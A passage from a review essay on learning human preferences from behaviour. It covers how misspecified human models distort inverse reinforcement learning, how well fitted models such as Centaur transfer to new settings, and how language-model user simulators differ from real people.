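|---|---|---|---|
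| −8 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −899 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

The mistake is trivial with the first pair, but with the second, an assistant that used the real discount factor would tell the person to stay at home. If the researcher had the discount factor right, the choice between the pairs wouldn't matter as long as the pool kept its usual hours. The error of 0.01 matters so much in the second row because the method allows enormous rewards that nearly cancel.

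The same thing can happen when the researcher is wrong about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with slippery ground, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. In an example with invented numbers, one person gets a reward of 1 for any of these moves, while another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so they behave identically on slippery ground if their rewards for moving left are the negatives of these. On firm ground, the second person would rather go left. A researcher who thought the ground was firm would infer that both like going right. If the ground were slippery only one time in a hundred, the example would still work, but the second person's reward for each diagonal move would have to be 299.

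Skalse and Abate also show that two people can behave almost identically and have opposite preferences. For example, a viewer with a gap of 0.01 in favour of watching watches 50.25 percent of the time, and one with the same gap against it watches 49.75 percent of the time. Neither viewer loses much if the researcher confuses them. But Skalse and Abate prove that excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping terms, which don't affect choices.

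### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they start with a worst case. They consider continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset, they can construct a hypothetical person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed model and for whom every recorded action was the most likely one. Yet the method's estimate of that person's reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

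In Hong and colleagues' illustration, both the actions and the reward parameter run from 0 to 1, and a person with a parameter near 0 should prefer actions near 0. This person also greatly overvalues a range of actions around 1, but the range is so narrow that it hardly affects their overall behaviour. If the dataset consists of one action from that range, the method will infer a parameter near 1. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely to happen by accident, because someone constructing the example has to look at the data first to know where to put the range.

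Their main result is a limit on the error under two assumptions:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D is the divergence between the person's real policy and the model's, averaged over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so there is some point in improving a model that will never be perfect. (A lower limit doesn't mean that every improvement in the model reduces the error, though.)

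The first assumption is that only one reward fits the data best. The bound compares the estimate with the one the correct model would have given on the same data, so it leaves out ordinary sampling error.

The second assumption, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, c is the smallest possible product of their probabilities. It is about 0.19 if the options' Q-values differ by at most 1.1, but about 0.007 if they can differ by as much as 5, which makes the limit 28 times as loose. The guarantee is therefore weakest for very consistent people, because it is hard to infer the size of their preferences from their choices.

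Hong and colleagues also prove that the error in the discount factor limits the divergence D. With two actions, rewards of at most 10, and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, their formula allows D to be as high as 36. For the swimmer, who values the ride at −8 and the swim at 10, the actual value of D at home is about 0.001. The limit does shrink as the error shrinks, but it is far too loose to reassure anyone about a particular user.

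### Landers and lava

The experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that errors are often much smaller than the theory allows. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. The program was given everything except the value of the goal, which it had to estimate within a range of 1 to 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in the estimated value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the person's policy and the model's.

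They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from 10,000 recorded actions. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players' combined games and treated this imitation as the true human policy. They then mixed more and more of the imitation into a model of a nearly optimal player. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the model came closer to the imitation.

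This is weaker evidence about people than it seems. The imitation is itself a simulated user, built from the pooled data of ten players who may have made different mistakes. The model improved because the researchers mixed in the right answer. Someone modelling a real user doesn't have that answer, and may correct one bias while making another worse. There was also only one number to learn, and the researchers had told the players where to land.

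### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that one reward fits best, for leaving log-concavity largely unexamined, and for measuring error by the distance between parameters. Gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close by that measure, although they represent opposite preferences. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They give a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity, in which going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

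The theorems don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume away the cases that Skalse and Abate use to show what can go wrong. In the pool example, raising the value of the ride by 9 and lowering that of the swim by 10 leaves every choice probability unchanged. The likelihood is flat in that direction, so c would have to be zero, and the limit on the error would be infinite.

The source of the restriction matters in practice, because an assumption made for convenience can keep an estimate stable under small errors in the discount factor without making it right. Economists, for example, often assume that staying at home and leaving the pool without swimming are both worth 0. If that is true, using a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.89 shifts the estimated value of the ride only from −8 to −8.1. If the person is instead the one described earlier, who only hates wasting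 a trip, the estimate is just as stable but wrong about both the ride and the swim.

Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards to get around their own results, and note that the true reward has to be among those that remain. That is easy to arrange for landing a spacecraft on a pad, but nobody knows how to write the list for everything a person cares about. Large, ordinary biases can also do damage without an adversary. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming Boltzmann rationality could be worse than ignoring the user's behaviour. In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate leave open whether a result like theirs holds for people who discount hyperbolically.

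### Options the user never considered

A model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But because the shopper saw only one packet, the purchase is no evidence of which of the two they would prefer.

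Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best route they knew of across a grid with lava. The robot inferred their reward from that choice, using its own list of the routes they might have considered. The researchers then measured how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the person's real list. The table gives the average loss over 24 trials of each kind. (A negative loss is a gain.)

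| Who has the best route on their list | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Leaves some routes out | 0.04 |
| Both | Adds extra routes | −0.04 |
| Both | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | Adds extra routes | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | Does both | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. When both lists included the best route and the robot's also had extra ones, the robot even did slightly better on average than with the right list, although it tended to be less confident about the person's reward. Freedman and colleagues prove that such gains and losses cancel exactly if the person would choose the same route from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's, with the other being the robot's. Real oversights aren't balanced like that, since people regularly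 miss options that are on a complete map.

The last row includes one loss of 24.7. In an example of this kind, the person knows only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, so the robot infers that the person prefers long routes with more lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes this kind of disaster less likely. But the peanut example belongs in the fourth row, where the robot's list is already too long. Their advice would reduce the rare disasters but cause more ordinary errors. They also drew most of the lists at random, which they say isn't realistic.

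### A simpler map in the user's head

People also overlook options because they plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine that Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She assumes all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who thinks she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

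Rane and colleagues modelled this using mazes with two goals and blocks that had gaps in them. In the hardest case, the simulated walker didn't notice the gaps, so it could reach its favourite goal in only one of three mazes. A standard program confidently inferred that the walker preferred the other goal, because it went there twice. A program that also estimated whether the walker knew about the gaps got the preference right, because it could allow for the walker having had no alternative on those two visits and a free choice when it went to its favourite.

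The researchers showed the same walks to 100 people and asked whether the walker had noticed the gaps and which goal it preferred. People's answers about the goals were closer to the second program's. But the researchers had told that program exactly what the walker might be missing. A real pedestrian may also be wrong about opening hours, or think the bakery has closed down.

### Ninety-nine dull days

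Long plans create a different problem, because the evidence about a person's goal may be a very small part of the record. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 percent of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors would make it less accurate than the first.

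Maximum likelihood doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose the first model assigns the boring task a 99 percent probability every day, so its prediction is badly wrong only on the last day. It still fits better than a model that has the right goal but assigns each day's action a probability below about 94.5 percent. The fit counts every day equally, even though the person did the earlier days' work for the sake of day 100. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the first model would predict that the person would ignore it and keep doing the boring task.

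A richer record might help. If it shows that a student reads only the chapters that will be on the exam, the student probably isn't reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept this objection, but warn that simple models have sometimes predicted better than more realistic ones. The record may also stop too early. A website's log can include a student's reading every evening but not that they later passed the exam and got an internship. Many datasets contain only short snapshots of many people, so researchers can't easily tell whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan.

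In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random errors assigns a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the model attributes the whole episode to randomness, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

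Even a model that predicts well in every situation can be wrong about what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A model in which he values smoking would predict this correctly. We might still think that he is addicted or in denial, and that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. Further predictions about his smoking wouldn't show whether he values it.

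### Fitting people to the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) test three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which builds on the delivery game described earlier. They tried showing participants the quantities that a model assumes they use, such as the total reward in each clip, training participants to judge clips in a particular way, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects, bringing people's preferences closer to the intended model.

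The researchers want to change only how people express their preferences, not what they want. This is a sensible aim, and doctors do something similar when they explain what a 10 on a pain scale means. In the delivery game, the researchers could check the result because they had assigned the rewards. Someone judging a chatbot's answers has no list of rewards to add up. Training may teach people to give consistent judgments that fit the model, whether or not those judgments reflect what they care about.

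A good fit is also weaker evidence once people have been trained to produce it. Training can even remove information. If the swimmer and the bus enthusiast both learn to judge clips by regret, a researcher can no longer tell them apart by their answers. To test whether training helped, the researcher would have to use the learned rewards to predict what people do later, in situations where nobody has told them how to choose.

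## How well do models fitted to real people predict them in new settings?

A researcher who fits a model to real people can't compare its parameters with the true values, but can compare its predictions with what people do next. How much a correct prediction proves depends on how new the situation is. For the person who goes to the swimming pool on 73 percent of Fridays, the easiest test is to leave some Fridays out of the fitting and predict them. The swimmer's reward and the bus enthusiast's reward both pass this test, and so does a program that only counts the trips. Predicting other people's Fridays shows whether the model describes more than one person, but it doesn't distinguish the two rewards either. Predicting behaviour in a new task is harder, because the model must have captured something that the old and new tasks share. A change in the environment, such as the pool closing on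 half of all evenings, does distinguish the swimmer from the bus enthusiast.

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) assess research on travel. They treat success on held-out trips as evidence of how well a model predicts trips by the same population on the same roads. To judge whether a model has recovered what travellers want, they ask for an intervention or data with known parameters. They find only limited evidence from actual interventions or from models moved from one road network to another.

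### Putting a price on a lottery

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lose outside the data they were fitted to. It used 44 datasets from 14 papers in which people stated the sure sum of money they valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes. The datasets came from different groups of people, and many also used different lotteries. One study across countries supplied 30 of the datasets.

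The researchers compared two economic models with two general-purpose learning programs. Expected utility has one parameter, which sets how quickly the value of extra money diminishes. Cumulative prospect theory has four, which describe how people value gains and losses and how they distort probabilities. The learning programs, a random forest and a kernel regression, fit patterns in the data without any theory of risk.

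When the training and test answers came from the same group, the machine-learning models predicted better than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

They then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another, for every possible pair. They divided the resulting error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 means the transferred model predicted as well as the best directly fitted one. In the 2023 version of the paper, Andrews and colleagues report that the middle 90 percent of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both can transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest's bad cases are much worse. Tuning the learning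 programs in the usual way, by choosing the settings that best predicted held-out answers from the same group, made them transfer worse than they did with default settings.

The flexible programs predicted poorly when the questions changed, more than when the people did, so the problem doesn't seem to be overfitting to the quirks of one group. In the 30-country study, where nearly everyone priced the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. When the task was instead to train on one lottery and predict another, the economic models were further ahead than before.

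Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a group that values a 50 percent chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained only on this lottery predicts $3 for every lottery. An expected utility model fitted to the same lottery estimates how much the group dislikes risk. For a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise, it predicts a value just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, even though this lottery always pays at least $10.

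This is good evidence that the economic models captured something stable about how people's prices for different lotteries are related. It is weaker evidence about any individual's preferences, because each model used one set of parameters for a whole group. The learning programs also had little to learn from. The gap narrowed when they were trained on three groups instead of one, so it is unclear how well a flexible program would do with far more varied data.

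### A model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, converted data from 160 psychology experiments into text, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on this text, using a small add-on with 0.15 percent as many parameters as the original. The resulting model, Centaur, estimates the probability of each possible next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far.

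The table gives the model's scores, which are the average negative log probability it assigned to people's actual choices, so lower is better. In the first row, the experiments were in the training data but the participants weren't.

| What was new | Centaur | Specialised cognitive models | Llama without the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
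| The task (three options instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | none available | 1.92 |

A score of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of 64 percent to the choice a person made, and a score of 0.56 means 57 percent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The biggest difference is in the third row, where the specialised model had been fitted to a game with two options and did little better than blind guessing, which would score 1.10. The change in the number of options was smaller for Centaur, because its training data also included games with more than three options.

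The comparison also favours Centaur because Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to a participant by reading their earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit specialised models to each person separately. The results still show that a flexible model can transfer to new tasks if its training is varied enough, but not how much of Centaur's lead over the specialised models would remain in a fairer comparison.

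### What happens when Centaur plays alone

In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and then received the person's actual choice. A model can score well this way by predicting that people will repeat their earlier choices, as the habit model described earlier does. Namazova and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play whole games by itself, with its own choices fed back as input.

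In one game, the first option gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than plain Llama did. But when it played alone, it adapted to the swap less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. This test wasn't in Centaur's training data, and a specialised model beat Centaur at both predicting and playing.

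The two teams disagree about a third game, the horizon task. People with six choices left try the less familiar option more often than people with only one, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's average score, 54.1, was close to people's 52.8, and that it explored to a similar degree. Both findings may be correct, since they concern different statistics, and a player can match people's average score without matching their pattern of choices. But the horizon task was designed to measure that pattern, so the failure matters more to anyone who wants to try out an experiment on Centaur before running it on people.

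Other critics doubt that Centaur uses the instructions it reads. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it has a fundamental limitation in understanding them, and *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* is the title of another critique. If they are right, the magic carpets were an easy test. People's choices follow much the same pattern with carpets as with spaceships, so a program could predict them from the pattern and ignore the story. Binz and colleagues did not answer questions about the criticism before the publication of Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

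A more basic objection is that Centaur isn't a model of thinking. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), it proposes no mental mechanisms and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. The original paper partly answers this objection. In four economic games, Centaur predicted human players' responses with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 percent. People had also found the artificial player harder to predict. So the trained model is tuned to people, but the objection to the method remains, because the same training on the artificial player's moves might have tuned it to those.

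Even so, Centaur may be useful to psychologists. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and concluded that such theories can generalise to humans. The theories had to predict what share of people would choose each option in a pair. This differs from adapting over a long game, where Namazova and colleagues found Centaur weak.

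### From a prediction to a reward

Centaur outputs a policy, not a reward. Even if every probability were exactly right, a researcher trying to learn what people value would only be at the starting point of the proofs discussed earlier, which assume perfect knowledge of behaviour. A flawless Centaur could still help by predicting what a person would do if the pool began to close, which would supply the missing second environment without anyone having to close a pool. But its predictions would have to be accurate for changes the person has never faced, and the researcher would still have to assume a planner. In the simulated grid worlds described earlier, the method with the best predictions inferred the worst rewards.

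Binz and colleagues show how much human work it takes to turn a prediction into an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated as good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the best expert. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule didn't, and saw that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. A rule that mixes the two strategies scored 71.7, which is as good as Centaur, and is much easier to understand.

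The new rule describes how people use experts' ratings, which makes it part of a planner. It assumes that people want the better product, an assumption that came from the experiment's design. Many of the games in Centaur's training data also give players a goal, such as winning points. Such data can teach a program a lot about how people pursue a goal they have been given, but much less about which goals they would choose.

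### Pedestrians and drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward, and researchers have applied it to people as well as to simulated users. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. They assume that people consider future rewards only up to a limit that depends on the situation, whereas standard methods assume that people count all future rewards.

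Their method trains several planners that share one reward. For the pedestrians, these planners add up the reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learned estimate for everything after that. A separate program weights the planners according to the situation. The researchers held back 8 of the 40 street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, so the test used situations that weren't in the training data but the same people and the same two tasks. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked action was the one the person took, along with the score used for Centaur. Each task had five possible actions.

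| Method | Pedestrians: correct | Pedestrians: score | Drivers: correct | Drivers: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| Limited foresight, same mix throughout an episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Limited foresight, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 1.17 | 79.4% | 0.67 |
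| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

The new method clearly improves on standard IRL. Letting foresight vary with the situation accounts for about three points of the gain for pedestrians and four for drivers. But a program that imitated people without inferring any reward predicted them best. The scores are less impressive than the percentages, since giving all five actions equal probability would score 1.61. The new method picks the right action quite often but is far too confident when it is wrong.

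The new method's reward may have helped a little when the programs had to act by themselves. Its success rate at crossing the road differed from each participant's by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for direct imitation and 28 for standard IRL.

No one knows whether the inferred reward is correct. Kim and colleagues compared it with the reward from standard IRL and found correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from repeated runs of the new method correlated only slightly more strongly with each other, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the assumption about foresight, but both methods could share other mistakes. The participants were also playing for a score that rewarded progress and penalised collisions, so even a perfectly inferred reward might mostly describe the rules of the game.

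### What better routes means in Google Maps

The Google Maps project by Barnes and colleagues applied IRL on a far larger scale, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Barnes and colleagues judged quality by how well the model's preferred routes matched those that travellers took, so this is a substantial gain in prediction. If the match rate had been 50 percent, for example, a 16 percent improvement would raise it to 58 percent.

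The score measures how closely a model's suggestions match the roads drivers took, not time saved or whether travellers were happier with their journeys. If a driver takes a slow road because they don't know about a better one, a model that suggests the better road gets a lower score. A model also scores higher for repeating an app's recommendation when the driver took that road because the app recommended it.

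The score also doesn't show how far ahead travellers plan. Kim and colleagues note that a version of the Google Maps method that looks ten steps ahead predicts routes at least as well as one that looks all the way to the destination. Travellers who plan different distances ahead generally need different rewards to take the same route, so models that predict equally well can differ on what travellers want.

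Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces today's trips may fail to predict the effect of a toll or a road closure. Even the correct reward wouldn't be enough if many drivers changed their routes at once, because the new routes would become congested. Predicting that congestion also requires a traffic model.

### The same person twice

If a fitted parameter describes something lasting about a person, fitting the model again a few weeks later should give a similar value. Researchers usually check this with a test-retest correlation, which compares many people's estimates from two sessions. Kim and colleagues cite Enkavi and colleagues (2019), among others, for the finding that parameters from laboratory tasks are often not very stable across sessions.

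A low correlation between sessions can mean that people changed or that the estimates were noisy. Parameter recovery helps to separate the two. If people don't change and the errors in the two sessions are unrelated, estimates that correlate at r with the true values will correlate at about r² with each other across sessions. Given how well Stanley and colleagues recovered the parameters of their payoff game in simulation, perfectly stable people would show test-retest correlations of about 0.74 for altruism, 0.36 for guilt and 0.15 for the self-interest exponent. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.15 for the exponent in real participants couldn't conclude that their self-interest had changed between sessions.

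A model's estimates for individuals can change even when it is refitted to the same data. From their fitted model of drivers, Kim and colleagues calculated how much each person's foresight (how far ahead they looked) changed when another car was close. When they retrained the model on the same data from a different random starting point, these individual values agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.17 to 0.28. After averaging over three runs, they found that drivers with a larger upward shift in foresight described themselves as more impulsive (a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for their scores in the game). Among pedestrians the correlation was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. They suggest that impulsive people exaggerate whatever shift is typical for the task, which would explain the opposite signs, but they would need a third task to test this.

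A high test-retest correlation wouldn't show that a model predicts people in new settings either, because a wrong model can give the same wrong answer twice. The discount factor described earlier depended on the mix of questions, so repeating the same questionnaire would give the same value and never reveal the problem. To test prediction in new settings, a researcher would have to fit the model to a person's answers in one task and use it to predict what the same person does in another. The two driving and walking studies can't provide that test, because different people took part in each.

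## How do simulated users differ from real ones?

Most of the simulated users described so far were short programs whose parameters the researcher had set, so the researcher could check what a model had learned against the true values. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), simulated investors followed a formula that combines ordinary risk aversion with disappointment aversion, which makes people especially sensitive to bad outcomes. Language models learned the investors' risk aversion from their choices but consistently failed to learn their disappointment aversion.

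A hand-written generator, though, can produce only the behaviour its author thought of. A simulated investor that picks portfolios by formula never misreads a question or loses patience with a website. Researchers therefore increasingly have a language model play the user. They give it a goal or a description of a person, and sometimes train it on records of real people. According to *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a hand-written generator has visible assumptions but simple behaviour, whereas a language model's output is remarkably human-like but partly unexplained.

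A prompt can tell a language model to act as a careful shopper with a budget of $50 without specifying the parameters of the shopper's preferences, such as how much extra they would pay for a warmer coat. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for numbers of this kind, using flights, apartments and hotels as examples. The answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. A researcher therefore has no true value to compare an estimate with for anything the prompt leaves out. If the prompt includes the user's goal of returning an air purifier, the researcher can check whether an assistant worked that out, but not whether it correctly estimated how much the user cared.

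Simulated users can also have the wrong average behaviour, too little variety, or the wrong reactions to change. Suppose real viewers of a video app watch four videos a night on average, with some watching one and others ten. If simulated viewers watch six on average, the average is wrong. If they all watch exactly four, the average is right but there is too little variety. They might even match real viewers in both respects until the app turns off autoplay, when real viewers drop to two videos and the simulated ones carry on as before. Wrong reactions are the most serious of these faults for a learned user model, because the model needs reactions to a change to tell viewers who want to keep watching from those who find it hard to stop.

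### Customers who are too easy to serve

Tau-bench tests AI agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

They summarise the results in a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four of the scores compare how simulators and people talk, using measures like the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H is the human value, then

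score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people, which gives a score of 48. The other two scores compare the agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty and users' ratings of it afterwards. The table shows the scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index, next to those for separate groups of people compared with each other.

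| What the score compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style (length, politeness, punctuation) | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much users reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

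Style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the difference. The style score even counts dashes, which are weak evidence of what a customer wants, so the overall index is a poor measure of whether a simulator is suitable for research on preferences.

People typed three words or fewer in 29 percent of their messages, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o, and often gave details only when the agent asked. In one task, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier and GPT-4o took three. Simulators also used less accusatory language. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. However, it succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to act like users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role.

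Better instructions didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But its share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

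The index mostly compares averages, so it could give a high score to a simulator whose customers are all alike. It is also a weak measure of how customers react to the agent, because the researchers counted expressions of frustration throughout each conversation without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The human participants were also acting, and someone paid to return an imaginary air purifier may be more patient than someone who has a broken one at home.

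### Behaviour that simulators miss or invent

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured variety more directly. They took real conversations about coding and writing from WildChat, a large collection of chats between people and AI assistants. A language model inferred each user's goal, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with a new assistant.

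1. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to answers.
2. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. They compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster.

For the last step they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, introduced earlier, in both directions. One direction measures how much real behaviour the simulator misses, and the other measures how much it produces that real users don't show. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, reflects both problems.

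The clusters seem meaningful. Fifteen people saw three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 87 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

Real users with similar goals differed from each other by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator for coding, diverged from real users by 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. Some of this gap may arise because the real users had talked to older assistants, but the details fit what Zhou and colleagues found. In coding conversations, Gemini reproduced requests for alternatives, rejections of a proposed solution and corrections of errors, but not terse messages, blunt orders or businesslike exchanges. It was also friendlier, adding greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely offered.

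More capable models don't reliably simulate users better. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters came closer to real users than the one with 70 billion, although larger models did better in the Gemma and gpt-oss families. In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model was closer to real users before its developers trained it to be an assistant than afterwards. That training may contribute to the difference between simulated and real users, because it rewards a model for being patient and helpful.

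The two studies produced different results for one specialised simulator, HumanLM-opinion. It scored 0.247 on coding, almost level with Gemini, but only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index. Asking for help with code and playing a customer with a detailed script are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

Simulated users can also vary less than real ones in the parameters of a user model. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted the same model of risk-taking to people and to agents run by Llama-3.3-70B without personas. The average risk preference was 0.74 for people and 0.65 for the agents, but the standard deviation was 0.33 for people and 0.19 for the agents. A researcher who tested a method on these agents would learn little about how it handles unusually bold or cautious people.

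### Where people click

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, found the same lack of variety in a much simpler behaviour. In a first-click test, designers show people a picture of a page and ask where they would click to do something, such as activating a membership. The researchers took 12 tests that organisations had run for their own purposes, with 45 tasks and 3,431 participants, and asked GPT-4.1 to predict how a group with the same characteristics as the participants would click.

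GPT-4.1 picked the element people clicked most in 71 percent of tasks, but its pattern of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53 percent. People clicked on an average of 9.0 different elements per task, and the simulated group on 5.4. GPT-4.1 usually put nearly all its clicks on one element related in meaning to the task. It failed to reproduce many human mistakes, such as clicking on a similar label that means something else, although designers run these tests largely to find such mistakes. GPT-5.2 with reasoning spread its clicks over 6.5 elements but matched people's choices no better.

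All three researchers have ties to UXtweak, a company that provides user research tools, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They also had the model choose from a written list of clickable elements, because it couldn't reliably locate them in the picture. The list may have led it to match words instead of using the picture. Still, anyone who uses current models for this purpose faces the same difficulty.

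### Customers who never walk away

In the studies so far, people had little at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, in which an AI agent talked to parents seeking a match for their adult child. The parent ended up paying in 793 of them.

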